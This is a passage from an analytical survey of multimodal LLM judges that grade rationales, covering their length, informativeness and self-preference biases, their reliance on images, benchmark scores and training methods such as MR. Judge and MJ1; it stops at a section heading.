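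The effect of the conservative instruction varied widely between judges. Gemma 3-12B's rejection rate nearly doubled, from 25.8% to 48.5%, but InternVL3.5-8B's fell by a percentage point. The instruction also made the judges reject more correct answers, up from 11.3% to 14.3%, so it mostly moved their threshold for accepting an answer part of the way back.

The test of solving first was weak. The prompt told the judge to determine its own answer, but the next sentence told it to output only a letter from A to D. A model with its reasoning turned off therefore had nowhere to work out the answer. A fairer test would have the judge answer the question in a separate call before seeing the explanation.

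### What a shifted threshold would do to a comparison

The study contains no pairwise comparisons, and its results don't carry over directly. When a judge compares two answers, it doesn't need a threshold, because it can choose whichever makes the stronger impression. If both answers come with equally convincing explanations, the boost should cancel out. Signal detection theory then predicts that a judge comparing a correct answer with a wrong one will choose correctly with probability

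P = Φ(d' / √2),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For Gemini 3 Flash, with a d' of 1.3, this is about 82% with or without the explanations.

The boost won't cancel if only the wrong answer has a convincing explanation. Suppose the explanation strengthens the judge's impression by the amount that c fell. Gemini 3 Flash's effective d' would drop from 1.31 to 1.04, and it would choose correctly 77% of the time. Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy would fall from 66% to 37%, so it would usually choose the wrong answer. If the explanation lowered the threshold instead, neither judge's choices would change. These predictions come from a simple model. To test them, researchers would need to give a judge the same two answers about the same image and vary which one had an explanation.

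### Taking the image away

Removing the image is another way to test how much a judge relies on the text. Chen and colleagues did this with GPT-4V in 2024. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.299 with no visual information and at 0.435 with a written description of the image. In pairwise comparisons without ties, it matched the human choice 86.8% of the time with no visual information and 87.8% with a description.

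Both of these pairwise figures exceed the 77.3% that GPT-4V reached with the image on the full benchmark, but that doesn't mean the image made its judgments worse. The test without images used about a tenth of the data or less, including 425 pairs, and GPT-4V judged only 355 of them when it had no description. If it declined the pairs that most obviously needed the image, the remaining ones were easier. The result is best read as an early hint that text alone often reveals which response people prefer.

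*When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (Zou, Sridhar and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test on a much larger scale, using 7,756 pairs from the same benchmark and the 1,247 pairs of VL-RewardBench. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o agreed with the human preference on 66.5% of pairs with the image and 65.5% without it. Across six judges, the image added at most 2.9 points on the first benchmark and 4.0 on VL-RewardBench. Two LLaVA models did slightly better without the image on the first benchmark.

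Zou and colleagues conclude that judges are "nearly blind to images", which is a stronger claim than their numbers support. If the text already predicts most human preferences, a judge can use the image and still gain little accuracy from it.

Cai and colleagues also replaced the images with blank ones, but they scored the judges on whether the answer was correct, which is harder to guess from the text. With real images and no explanations, 11 judges rejected wrong answers 17 percentage points more often than correct ones. With blank images the difference fell to six points, so the judges did use the images. But an explanation could partly take the image's place in persuading them. With blank images, they rejected 59.9% of wrong answers that came without an explanation and 37.1% of those that came with a plain one.

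### Preferring the more informative answer

According to Zou and colleagues, judges respond to how informative the text is, meaning how far an answer goes beyond a minimal reply by adding facts, explanations or context. In one of their examples, the judge compares two answers to a question about the name of a park. The first answer is that the name isn't visible in the photograph. The second is a name, with the claim that it is inscribed on a bench. The judge chooses the second answer, although the same model, when asked directly, replies that the photograph doesn't show the name.

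To measure this preference, the researchers had GPT-4o decide from the text alone which answer in each pair was more informative. People agreed with its choice on 91–94% of a sample. The researchers then calculated each judge's accuracy separately for pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer and pairs where they had preferred the less informative one. On the first benchmark, GPT-4o was right on 85.3% of pairs where people had preferred the more informative answer and 26.3% of the others. Gemini 2.5 Flash was right on 79.9% and 39.3%, respectively.

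People preferred the more informative answer in 68% of these pairs, so a program that always chose that answer would have agreed with them slightly more often than any of the eight judges did. A judge can look reasonable on a benchmark like this even if it rarely checks answers against the image.

Some errors on the other 32% may not involve the image, since people may sometimes have preferred the less informative answer because it was clearer. These pairs may also be closer calls, but a judge that guessed on them would be right half the time, far above 26.3%. GPT-4o's figure may exaggerate the bias a little, because GPT-4o also decided which answers were more informative. The other judges' results don't have this problem.

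Longer answers are usually more informative, so the difference between GPT-4o's two accuracies could come from length rather than informativeness. When the researchers padded the shorter answer without adding information, the difference fell from 59.0 points to 44.6, so length explains some of the effect but not most of it.

One possible remedy is to have the judge answer the question first and use its own answer as a reference. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 26.3% to 31.8% on pairs where the less informative answer was better, but lowered it from 85.3% to 80.7% on the other pairs, so overall accuracy fell slightly. The judge began rejecting true details because its own answer didn't mention them.

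Zou and colleagues therefore propose BIRCH, in which the judge first corrects both candidate answers against the image and merges them into one reference that covers every detail in either answer. It then compares the original answers with this reference. GPT-4o's overall accuracy rose from 66.5% to 75.8%. On the pairs where the less informative answer was better, it rose to 45.3%, a large improvement but still below the 50% expected from random guessing.

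BIRCH takes about twice as long as an ordinary comparison and depends on how well the judge perceives images. LLaVA-1.6-34B gained less than three points from it. In one failure, an answer gave 5.2 million instead of the correct 5,200 million, and the judge copied the error into its reference. The method still looks promising for rationales about images, because it makes the judge check each claim before comparing the two texts.

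### Seeing correctly and judging wrongly

The park example suggests that a judge can recognize what is in an image and then fail to use that information. Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Perceptual Judgment Bias in Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured how often this happens. They took correct responses and changed only the visual details in them, such as a color, count or position, while keeping the reasoning fluent. A judge made an error if it failed to rank the correct response above the altered one. They also asked each judge the original question directly to see whether it could answer it.

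Qwen2.5-VL-7B made errors on 30.5% of the comparisons. In 14.0% of all comparisons it had also answered the question wrongly, and in 16.4% it had answered correctly but failed to prefer the correct response. For Flex-Judge-VL-7B, a model trained as a judge, these shares were 9.4% and 14.1%. For both models, more than half of the errors were on questions the model had answered correctly.

Perceiving the image correctly may still make a large difference. If a judge answers most questions correctly, many of its judging errors will occur on those questions even if its error rate on them is low. Answering the question is also an imperfect test of what the judge perceived. A model might correctly name the smallest of three consoles but fail to detect that a response gets the color of one wrong.

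The judges identified the correct response more than 80% of the time when the altered response contained both false visual claims and bad reasoning, but their accuracy was over ten points lower when only the visual claims were wrong. A benchmark whose false rationales are also badly argued will therefore overstate how well a judge checks the image.

As a remedy, Park and colleagues trained judges on about 3,000 sets of three responses: a correct one, one with a visual error, and one with both a visual error and faulty reasoning. A judge earned the full reward for ranking them in that order, and less the further its ranking was from it. Flex-Judge's error rate fell from 23.5% to 14.3%. The largest reduction, from 14.1% to 7.6%, was in cases where it could answer the question.

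The improvement may be smaller on natural mistakes, because the researchers made the test errors much as they made the training errors. Agreement with human preferences on ordinary pairs, excluding ties, rose only from 62.3% to 64.5%. In a separate comparison using 10,000 training examples and the same kind of reward, ordinary preference data raised agreement to 64.1%, and responses with planted visual errors raised it to 64.4%. Planted errors seem to teach a judge to catch contradictions with the image, but they add very little to its agreement with people on ordinary pairs.

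## Preferences for length, style and familiar models

Judges may also favor a rationale because of its length, its style or the model that wrote it. These preferences are hard to measure because the favored rationale may also be the better one.

### Longer rationales

Suppose one rationale says that the middle console is shorter and narrower than its neighbors. A second adds that all three consoles are the same distance from the camera, so perspective can't explain the difference. A judge should prefer the second, which is longer but also better. A third is as long as the second but only repeats the first one's claim three times in different words. It is no better than the first, so a judge that prefers it to the first has a length bias. The cleanest test for this bias is therefore to lengthen a rationale without changing its meaning and check whether the judge prefers the longer version.

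*Judging the Judges: A Systematic Evaluation of Bias Mitigation Strategies in LLM-as-a-Judge Pipelines* (2026) tested five judges this way on text. Three preferred padded answers, with bias scores of 0.24 to 0.44, where zero is neutral. Claude slightly preferred the shorter answers (−0.12), and GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04). When the longer answer was complete and the shorter one was cut off, every judge chose the complete one in at least 88% of pairs, so a judge can evidently reward completeness without rewarding padding.

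The best recent measurements of length preference with images come from M-JudgeBench, the 2026 benchmark by Chen and colleagues that tests judges on chains of thought. One part pairs a short chain with a long one about the same visual problem, and only one of them reaches the correct answer. If errors were equally easy to spot in both, a judge that ignored length would be about equally accurate whichever chain was correct. The last column of the table gives equal weight to pairs where the short chain is correct and pairs where the long one is.

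| Judge | Accuracy, short chain correct | Accuracy, long chain correct | Share choosing the long chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 33.5% | 79.4% | 73% |
| GPT-5, thinking off | 42.2% | 76.9% | 67% |
| GPT-5, thinking on | 47.4% | 72.0% | 62% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 61.2% | 74.5% | 57% |
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 52.6% | 46% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 65.2% | 52.0% | 43% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 76.9% | 40.3% | 32% |

Some judges have a large length bias, and its direction varies between judges. Part of the bias may be a preference for particular models' writing, because only two models, Seed1.6-VL and GLM-4.5V, wrote the long chains. GPT-4.1 wrote some of the short chains and none of the long ones, so self-preference can't explain its bias toward long chains. All these judges date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may have different biases.

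A harder part of the benchmark pairs a bare correct answer, such as "Final Answer: X", with a detailed chain of reasoning that reaches a wrong answer. GPT-4.1 chose the correct answer in 4.4% of these pairs, Qwen3-VL-8B in 2.7% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 23.3%. The paper attributes this to length bias, but I think that only partly explains it. The researchers used questions on which none of their models had produced a correct chain, so the judges may well have taken the wrong answers to be correct. A bare answer also gives a judge no reasoning to check, and if the task is to grade rationales, a response without one arguably should lose.

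Zou and colleagues measured length bias in pairwise comparisons of ordinary answers about images. GPT-4o was 32.9 percentage points more accurate when people had preferred the longer answer than when they had preferred the shorter one. This gap is much smaller than the 59-point gap they found for informativeness. It may also overstate the bias, because if people usually prefer longer answers, an uncertain judge does best by guessing that the longer one is better. In M-JudgeBench, GPT-4o slightly favored short reasoning chains, so the direction of its length bias seems to depend on the kind of text it judges.

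### A judge's own answers

Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favor its own outputs, which may be justified if those outputs are better. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested this on mathematics and code, where answers can be checked for correctness. They found that stronger models preferred their own answers mainly because those answers were better. Most judgments about the quality of a rationale can't be checked this way.

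Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, instead looked for answers of equal quality. Twenty models answered 100 text questions, and GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with others that had nearly the same score, seeing each pair in both orders. The self-preference score is

β = ρ − ρ₀,

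where ρ is the share of pairs in which the model chose its own answer both times. For ρ₀, the model compared answers by two other models, one of which the researchers had designated as the target, and ρ₀ is the share of pairs in which it chose the target both times.

Eight models favored their own answers, nine favored other models' answers, and three showed little preference either way. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the strongest self-preference. It chose its own answer both times in 74.1% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 43.4%, a difference (β) of 0.307. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favored other models' answers most strongly, choosing its own both times in 19.3% of pairs, compared with a baseline of 42.2% (β = −0.229). LongCat showed this self-preference even though it identified the better answer in 87% of pairs with a large difference in quality.

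Subtracting the baseline doesn't remove general preferences for length and style, although Yang and colleagues write that it does. Their formula counts every pair of other models' answers twice, with each answer as the target once. If the judge gives a consistent verdict on a pair, the target wins in one count and loses in the other, regardless of why the judge preferred the winner. The baseline is therefore about half the share of consistent verdicts, and subtracting it corrects only for position bias. If LongCat favors a style that it also writes in, β counts this as self-preference.

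A β near zero doesn't necessarily mean that a judge is neutral. Llama 3.2 3B had a β of −0.001, but its baseline of 0.7% implies that it preferred the same answer after the order changed in only about 1.4% of pairs. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro determined which answers were of "equal quality", and they may have missed real strengths in LongCat's answers.

Other work on text also suggests that style matters. *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used three other models as the standard of quality, found that both response style and a judge's post-training data affect self-preference. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng reduced self-preference in pairwise comparisons by replacing a few words with synonyms. But paraphrasing away all the stylistic cues could reverse this reduction, which they take to mean that self-preference does not depend on wording alone. One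 plausible reason is that a judge agrees with the content of its own answers. This could be a serious problem with images, because a model that overlooks the disc drive when writing a rationale may well overlook it again when judging that rationale.

*MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) found some self-preference in every multimodal judge it tested. The bias was relatively strong in InternVL2.5-8B and Gemini 2.5 Pro and relatively weak in GPT-4o. Qwen models also tended to favor each other, with positive scores in nine of 12 pairings of a Qwen judge with another Qwen model. This is only suggestive evidence of a family preference, because nine or more scores would be positive about 7% of the time if each were equally likely to be positive or negative.

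### The style of reasoning models

Judges can also share a preference for other companies' models. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) compared short stories by reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, with stories by models without that training. Of the 60 pairs, 40 compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o and 20 compared DeepSeek-R1 with DeepSeek-V3. Seven students of English and psychology chose the better story in each pair. A judge built from Llama and Qwen models rated each story separately from 1 to 5 on five qualities, and the story with the higher average won.

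The judge preferred the reasoning model's story in 98.3% of pairs, while readers gave it 55.2% of their votes. These percentages somewhat exaggerate the difference, because readers disagreed a great deal, which pulls their share of votes toward 50%, while a small but steady advantage in ratings can win almost every pair. On the DeepSeek stories, an average advantage of 0.21 points gave the reasoning model 19 wins out of 20. But readers gave that model just 42.9% of their votes, and the judge matched their preferences only 30% of the time, so noisy votes can't fully explain the gap.

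The researchers had validated this judge on 97 older stories with human ratings, where they chose the best configuration for each quality and reached an average rank correlation of 0.644 with people. That figure is probably optimistic, because they used the same stories to choose the configurations and to test them. The older set also included stories by people and by much weaker models, so the differences in quality were large. The new stories were so evenly matched that the readers barely agreed with each other (a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.07). The new stories may also have had a polish that was a good sign of quality in the older set but no longer distinguished better stories from worse.

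The cause of the preference is unclear. The judge gave higher scores to stories with shorter sentences, and GPT-5's sentences were on average 6.5 words shorter than GPT-4o's. The two DeepSeek models hardly differed in sentence length, yet the judge still preferred the reasoning model. Familiar wording doesn't seem to be the cause either, because the reasoning models' text was less predictable to Llama 3.1 70B, one of the models in the judge.

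This study involved no images, and taste matters more in judging fiction than in judging a rationale about three consoles. But the validation problem also applies to rationales. A judge that agreed with people about rationales from 2024 needs to be checked again before it grades rationales from a model with a different style.

### The same pair in another language

Laskar and colleagues tested whether a multimodal judge's verdict depends on the language of the text. Their benchmark, MM-JudgeBench, contains more than 60,000 pairs of answers about images in 25 languages. Gemini 3 Pro translated the English originals, so the image, the content of the answers and the correct verdict should be the same in every language. In one example, an answer describing a dog tied to a bench wrongly says the bench has an inscription. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rejects this answer in English but prefers it in French,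 citing the inscription as a correct detail.

On the general questions, which come from VL-RewardBench, the strongest judges' accuracy varied little between languages. GPT-5 was right on 81.7% of pairs in English and 80.6% in Kazakh, the hardest language for most judges. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 78.6% to 75.7%, InternVL-3.5-14B from 62.0% to 53.3%, and Gemma 3 27B from 50.2% to 40.1%. Poor translations can also lower accuracy. When Laskar and colleagues used a much weaker translator, the average for Qwen3-VL-32B fell from 68.8% to 58.1%. But GPT-5 did almost as well in Kazakh as in English, which suggests that the main translations kept the information a judge needs. Most of the drop in Kazakh therefore probably comes from the judges rather than the translations.

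Laskar and colleagues also write that some cheaper models do badly in other languages despite strong English performance. Their results for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite don't fit this description, because it was a poor judge in English too, scoring 40.2% there and averaging 40.8% across all the languages.

Position bias was stronger outside English. The average difference in accuracy between the two orders rose from 15.8 to 31.2 percentage points for InternVL-3.5 models, from 5.1 to 10.0 for Gemma 3 and from 11.0 to 14.4 for Qwen3-VL. Running both orders is therefore even more important when the rationales are not in English.

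The benchmark's length measurements are harder to interpret. They record how often a judge preferred a longer but incorrect answer, and they appear to be shares of the judge's errors, because they barely depend on its accuracy. On the general questions, Qwen3-VL-32B scored 39%, and InternVL-3.5-1B, which was right only half the time, scored 37%. A judge that guesses would score about the same, because the incorrect answer is the longer one in about that share of pairs, so there is little sign of length bias here. On questions about charts, Qwen scored 65% and InternVL scored 50%, which suggests that Qwen leans toward longer answers. However, GPT-5 supplied the correct verdicts for the charts, so this lean is relative to GPT-5. In a check of 300 chart pairs, at least two of three people agreed with GPT-5 93.5% of the time.

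### Instructions, length control and outside judges

Telling a judge to ignore length is the easiest remedy, but there is little evidence that it is enough. Laskar and colleagues asked for "no unnecessary verbosity" in their prompt, and the bias on charts still appeared. In M-JudgeBench, three specialized judges were told to put the accuracy of the answer first, but they chose the bare correct answer over the wrong reasoning chain in only 4–6% of pairs. Neither study reports results for the same judges without the instruction, so it may have helped a little. Tripathi and colleagues' text judges also kept picking winners by style after being told to consider only formatting.

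A researcher can control for length directly by comparing only rationales of similar length or by adding a term to the Bradley-Terry model:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(q_i − q_j + γ(L_i − L_j)))),

where L is length and γ is the effect of length on the verdict. Setting the length difference to zero then estimates who would win at equal length. The danger is that γ includes merit as well as bias, so the correction can penalize a system whose longer rationales contain more evidence. Fitting the same model to human verdicts helps, because only the part of γ that people don't share is a bias relative to them.

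Equalizing answer lengths also doesn't remove related preferences. When Zou and colleagues did this, Gemini 2.5 Flash's informativeness gap fell only from 40.6 to 33.7 points. Changing the procedure had a larger effect on GPT-4o, whose length gap fell from 32.9 points to 16.9 when it used its own answer as a reference and to 20.3 with BIRCH, the more accurate of the two methods.

To reduce self-preference, Yang and colleagues had four of the most biased judges choose separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority choice. This reduced the bias measure β by 31.5% on average. LongCat's β fell by 69.9%, so the other three judges' must have fallen by less than 20% on average. Asking judges to reason before giving a verdict sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

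Using a judge from another model family is an easy way to avoid direct self-preference, but it does not remove preferences that several families share. The judge in the story-writing study used no GPT or DeepSeek model and still preferred the reasoning models from both families.

### Panels of judges

Averaging several judges reduces errors that differ between them. It can't remove a bias they share. If three judges each give longer rationales 0.4 points too many, their average is also 0.4 points too high, and adding more judges with the same bias won't change that. A majority vote can make matters worse. If each judge picks the longer but worse rationale 70% of the time, and their verdicts are otherwise independent, a majority of three will pick it

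0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 78%

of the time.

M-JudgeBench found that two judges had opposite biases in one test and the same bias in another. When choosing between a short reasoning chain and a long one, GPT-4.1 chose the long chain 73% of the time and Qwen3-VL-4B chose it 32% of the time. These preferences nearly cancel, averaging 52%, but neither judge was more than 59% accurate on these pairs. When choosing between a correct answer given without reasoning and a wrong chain, both judges chose the wrong chain in more than 95% of cases, so no way of combining their votes would have helped much.

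The five configurations in the story-writing study also shared a bias toward the reasoning models. Each one, used alone, preferred those models in 87–99% of the comparisons that weren't ties, averaged over the five qualities.

Panels work better against self-preference because each judge favors a different model. If one of three judges scores its own model 0.3 points too high, the average is only 0.1 too high. Models used as judges still have an advantage over models that aren't. Not letting judges grade their own models avoids this, but then different panels grade different models, and some panels will be stricter than others.

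*CAREBench* (2026), a text benchmark of risks to children, used three judges that graded responses from their own model families as well as others. It found no strong pattern of judges favoring their own families. Weighting the judges unequally raised the panel's kappa with human labels from 0.50 to 0.55.

In *UDA*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues found that preference biases differ considerably between text judges and proposed a method that reduces the judges' disagreement in pairwise comparisons. This would make rankings depend less on the choice of judge, but it can't reveal a bias that every judge has. To find a shared bias, researchers need human verdicts on pairs where the worse rationale has the feature that judges may favor, such as a short correct rationale paired with a long one that misdescribes the image.

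## How accurate current judges are and what training adds

Each item in a judge benchmark has an image, a question, two responses and a trusted label that marks one response as better. Some labels record which response people preferred, so the clearer or fuller one may win even when both are accurate. Others record which response reached the known correct answer, so a judge that can solve the problem itself can score perfectly without reading the reasoning.

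A judge that guesses between two responses is right 50% of the time, or 25% if it has to be right in both orders. Researchers often leave out easy pairs, so a judge that scores 70% wouldn't necessarily be right on 70% of ordinary pairs. For *Multimodal RewardBench 2*, Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues (2025) ran nine judges on pairs of generated images and dropped every pair on which at least 90% of the verdicts agreed. This removes pairs that the judges all got right or all got wrong, so a bias that every judge shares will hardly affect the scores.

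### VL-RewardBench and Multimodal RewardBench

*VL-RewardBench* (2024) has three parts, on general questions, hallucination and reasoning. The table compares GPT-4o with an open model, LLaVA-OneVision, and three trained judges. LLaVA-Critic is a version of LLaVA-OneVision trained to evaluate responses. In *MR. Judge*, Pi, Bai and colleagues (2025) trained a judge to reason before giving a verdict. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) left Qwen3-VL-32B unchanged and trained only a linear formula that turns its internal activations into a score. They trained the formula to score a real caption above a copy with an altered detail, such as a red fence changed to blue.

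| Judge | General | Hallucination | Reasoning | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 32.2% | 20.1% | 57.1% | 29.6% |
| LLaVA-Critic-7B | 47.7% | 45.5% | 58.7% | 49.6% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 67.6% | 70.5% | 65.8% |
| Linear formula on Qwen3-VL-32B | 47.5% | 81.0% | 66.3% | 72.4% |
| MR. Judge-7B | 68.7% | 83.2% | 61.4% | 75.5% |

These scores imply that about 60% of the pairs test hallucination and only a quarter test reasoning. MR. Judge beats GPT-4o by almost ten points overall but trails it by nine on reasoning, which is the part closest to grading rationales. GPT-5 scored higher overall than any of these judges, reaching 81.7% on the English pairs in Laskar and colleagues' test.

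*Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) contains 5,211 pairs in six domains, including knowledge, reasoning and safety. The best judges at the time, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 72%. In October 2026, Li and colleagues' formula scored 73.3% on the 4,711 publicly available pairs, barely ahead of GPT-4o's 72.8%.

An overall score on this benchmark can be misleading. In the safety and bias category, Li and colleagues' formula scored 99.8% with the 2B version of Qwen3-VL and 18.7% with the 8B version. They attribute the gap to the two versions having learned opposite preferences for response length. The 8B version therefore did worse overall, at 65.9% against 70.8%, even though it was more accurate in the other categories.

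### Bad reasoning behind a right answer

The reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, which is the most relevant to rationales, contains 1,000 pairs of responses to questions about images, many of them about spatial relations or several images. Three people checked the reasoning in each response that had the right answer. The better response in a pair always has the right answer and reasoning in which none of the three found a major error. In 676 pairs, the worse response has a wrong answer. In the remaining 324, it has the right answer but reasoning that all three considered seriously flawed, like the original console rationale.

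A judge that checked only the final answers, and did so perfectly, would get the 676 pairs right and half of the 324, scoring 83.8%, higher than any judge Hu and colleagues tested. The 324 pairs are therefore a better test of whether a judge can evaluate reasoning. The last two columns of the table give accuracy on all 324, calculated from the published breakdown, and on the 112 in which both responses are text only.

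| Judge | All 1,000 pairs | Both answers right | Both answers right, text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 79.5% | 74% | 75% |
| GPT-5 | 70.2% | 69% | 76% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.6% | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 56.6% | 58% | 61% |
| GPT-4.1 | 53.0% | 54% | 58% |
| GPT-4o | 51.9% | 51% | 56% |

The best judges still miss about a quarter of these errors, although three people agreed on every one. GPT-4o, which many papers have used as a judge, performs close to chance. The last column covers only 112 pairs, so its margin of error is about eight points, which is too large to show whether Gemini 3 Pro or GPT-5 is better at judging written rationales. Newer models may well do better than both.

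Hu and colleagues compare the judges with people, who they report are more than 90% accurate. But that figure comes from agreement between annotators on generated images, after the researchers removed the pairs with the most disagreement. There is no comparable human score for the reasoning part.

Some responses include pictures that the model drew or edited while reasoning, and every judge favored these responses. When only one response in a pair had pictures, GPT-5 was right on 88.2% of pairs if that response was the better one and 38.9% if it was the worse one. For Gemini 3 Pro, the difference between the two cases was 17.9 percentage points.

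### Applying one criterion at a time

A judge that can identify the better rationale overall may still be unable to apply a particular criterion. *Multi-Crit* tests this with 126 pairs of reasoning responses in which both answers are right or both are wrong, so a judge can't choose between them by checking the final answer. Doctoral students compared each pair on criteria such as visual grounding, logic, factual accuracy, exploration of alternatives and conciseness, and agreed closely (average kappa 0.81). In 109 of the pairs, each response was better on at least one criterion.

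The judge receives one criterion at a time, with an instruction to ignore everything else. The table shows its average accuracy on single criteria, how often it gets both verdicts right when two criteria conflict, and how often it gets every criterion right for a pair.

| Judge | Single criteria | Both conflicting criteria | Every criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 80.9% | 65.8% | 53.2% |
| o3 | 77.9% | 62.3% | 44.4% |
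| GPT-5 | 77.4% | 56.6% | 45.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.1% | 52.3% | 41.3% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 69.8% | 47.7% | 37.3% |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 59.5% | 13.2% | 11.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 55.3% | 25.6% | 16.7% |
| Guessing | 50% | 25% | about 10% |

The low scores in the last column may reflect the difficulty of getting two verdicts right, rather than confusion caused by conflicting criteria. On single criteria, o4-mini is right 80.9% of the time. If its errors were independent, it would get two verdicts right 0.809² = 65% of the time, almost exactly its score on conflicting criteria. It seems to apply each criterion about equally well whether or not another one conflicts with it.

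UnifiedReward, a judge trained from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scored 13% on conflicting criteria. It would have scored 35% if its errors were independent, and a judge that ignored the criterion and always chose the same response would score zero. Training made UnifiedReward slightly more accurate on single criteria, but apparently also made it repeat one overall preference whichever criterion it was asked about.

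Even the good scores may exaggerate how well judges apply criteria to content. Conciseness is one of the two criteria in 180 of the 281 conflicts, and a judge can often judge conciseness correctly by choosing the shorter response. It is harder to use such a shortcut for criteria that require checking the image. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest on visual grounding, at 79.0%, and o3 scored highest on factual accuracy, at 84.2%.

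*VisionQ* (Vu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent judges on comparing images rather than rationales. Its 309 questions come from figures in computer vision papers. Each shows two to four outputs from different methods, such as depth maps or edited photographs, and asks which is best on a named criterion. The correct answer is the output that the original paper's authors claimed was best. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 21 judges, at 68.6%, followed by GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.3-codex at about 63%. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 58%, and guessing would give 32.2%.

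The "experts" in this benchmark are authors assessing their own work, and the winner is always their own method or a variant of it. Two independent raters saw only the images and the question. In the 88 cases where both made a choice, one agreed with the authors 62.5% of the time and the other 68.2%. Some of the judges' errors may therefore be reasonable disagreements with the authors. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the authors' winner in 80.9% of the 47 questions where both raters did.

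When Vu and colleagues removed the criterion and asked only which output was better overall, the six judges they tested kept 86–97% of their accuracy. The researchers conclude that judges hardly use the criterion. That may be true, but the authors' method is often better overall too, so even a judge that followed the criterion perfectly might lose little accuracy without it. The conflicts in Multi-Crit are a better test, because a judge that ignores the criterion must get one of the two verdicts wrong.

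### Training by imitation and by reward

The simplest way to train a judge is to have it reproduce the ratings or preferences given to many example responses. LLaVA-Critic, which started from LLaVA-OneVision, learned this way. Its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was 25 points higher than LLaVA-OneVision's on hallucination but less than two points higher on reasoning. Its overall score of 49.6% is no better than guessing, so much of the improvement was that it stopped preferring the hallucinated answer.

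Reinforcement learning instead lets the judge write its own analysis and rewards it for reaching the right verdict. This requires sets of answers in which the best one is known. Pi and colleagues created them by having a model rewrite existing answers to questions about images to include deliberate errors, such as a misread label or a wrong calculation. The judge then had to pick the original from two to four candidates in random order.

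Before reinforcement learning, the 7B judge was trained to imitate long chains of reasoning. A text-only model generated these chains from a description of the image and a hint about which answer was correct, and references to the hint were then removed. On VL-RewardBench, the judge scored 70.3% with imitation alone, 72.7% with reinforcement learning alone and 75.5% with both. A majority vote over ten runs raised this to 79.5%.

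The judge's weak reasoning score may be partly due to those chains, since the model that wrote them was given the verdict but not the image. Even with ten votes, the judge reached only 65.2% on reasoning. Pi and colleagues don't report a score for the model they started from, so it isn't clear how much the training added.

### MJ1 and checking claims against the image

Kumar, Feng and Tang (2026) trained a judge, MJ1, to check the claims in responses against its own description of the image. Suppose it receives the console photograph, with the false rationale about a missing disc drive as A and the correct one about the console's size as B. MJ1 first describes the photograph, then lists the claims in each rationale and compares them with its description. If the description mentions the drive in the middle console, the comparison shows that A's claim is false. MJ1 then compares the rationales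 on criteria such as visual understanding, accuracy and reasoning quality, and gives each a different score from 1 to 10.

The description comes first because vision-language models tend to rely less on the image as their output gets longer. But the check depends on the quality of the description. If the description leaves out the drive, MJ1 has no basis for refuting A's claim. Both rationales are also already in the prompt when MJ1 describes the photograph, so a false claim might influence the description.

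Kumar and colleagues started from Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B, an open model that uses only 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters for each token. They first trained it to imitate examples of the procedure, then used reinforcement learning with the reward

R = R_format + R_correct + R_consistency.

The judge earns up to 0.2 from the first term for following the output format, and 1 from the second for preferring the right response. For the third term, a program cuts off the judge's output after the claim checks, swaps A and B in both the prompt and the remaining output, and has the judge redo the comparison and scores. The judge earns 1 if its preference follows the response to its new position. Before the researchers added this term, the judge chose A about twice as often as B. Afterwards, its choices were nearly even. But the judge's description of the photograph stays the same after the swap, so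 a judge that misread the photograph can still earn the consistency reward.

On the reasoning part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, MJ1 scored 76.4%, compared with 57.3% for the original model and 79.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. Averaged over all four parts, MJ1 scored 77.0% and Gemini 76.3%. That difference is too small to show that MJ1 is the better judge, but matching Gemini with such a small model is impressive.

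The procedure explains little of the gain. When the researchers gave the untrained model the MJ1 prompt instead of asking it to reason freely, its accuracy on 500 reasoning pairs rose from 53.4% to 55.1%, which could easily be noise. On image editing it rose from 62.4% to 66.2%. When they replaced the images with blank ones or ones from other questions, the untrained model's accuracy fell close to chance. This is good evidence that the model uses the image when it follows the procedure, but it doesn't show that the procedure causes this.

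Most of the 19-point gain on reasoning must therefore come from training. Kumar and colleagues don't report training runs without the claim checking or without the consistency reward, so we can't tell which part mattered. They also don't separate pairs with a wrong answer from pairs with only bad reasoning, so MJ1 might have become much better at checking answers and only slightly better at evaluating reasoning.

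Some of the gain from training may come from reducing position bias, as seems to have happened with a judge that Vu and colleagues trained. They showed Gemma-4-E4B, a small open model, each training question with its options in several orders, and its accuracy on questions from unseen papers rose from 50.4% to 61.0%. Training without the reordered copies raised accuracy by only two points. Averaging the untrained model's probabilities over the different orders raised accuracy by 9.7 points, nearly as much as training with the reordered copies, but took almost three times as many calls.

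### Whether the gains carry over

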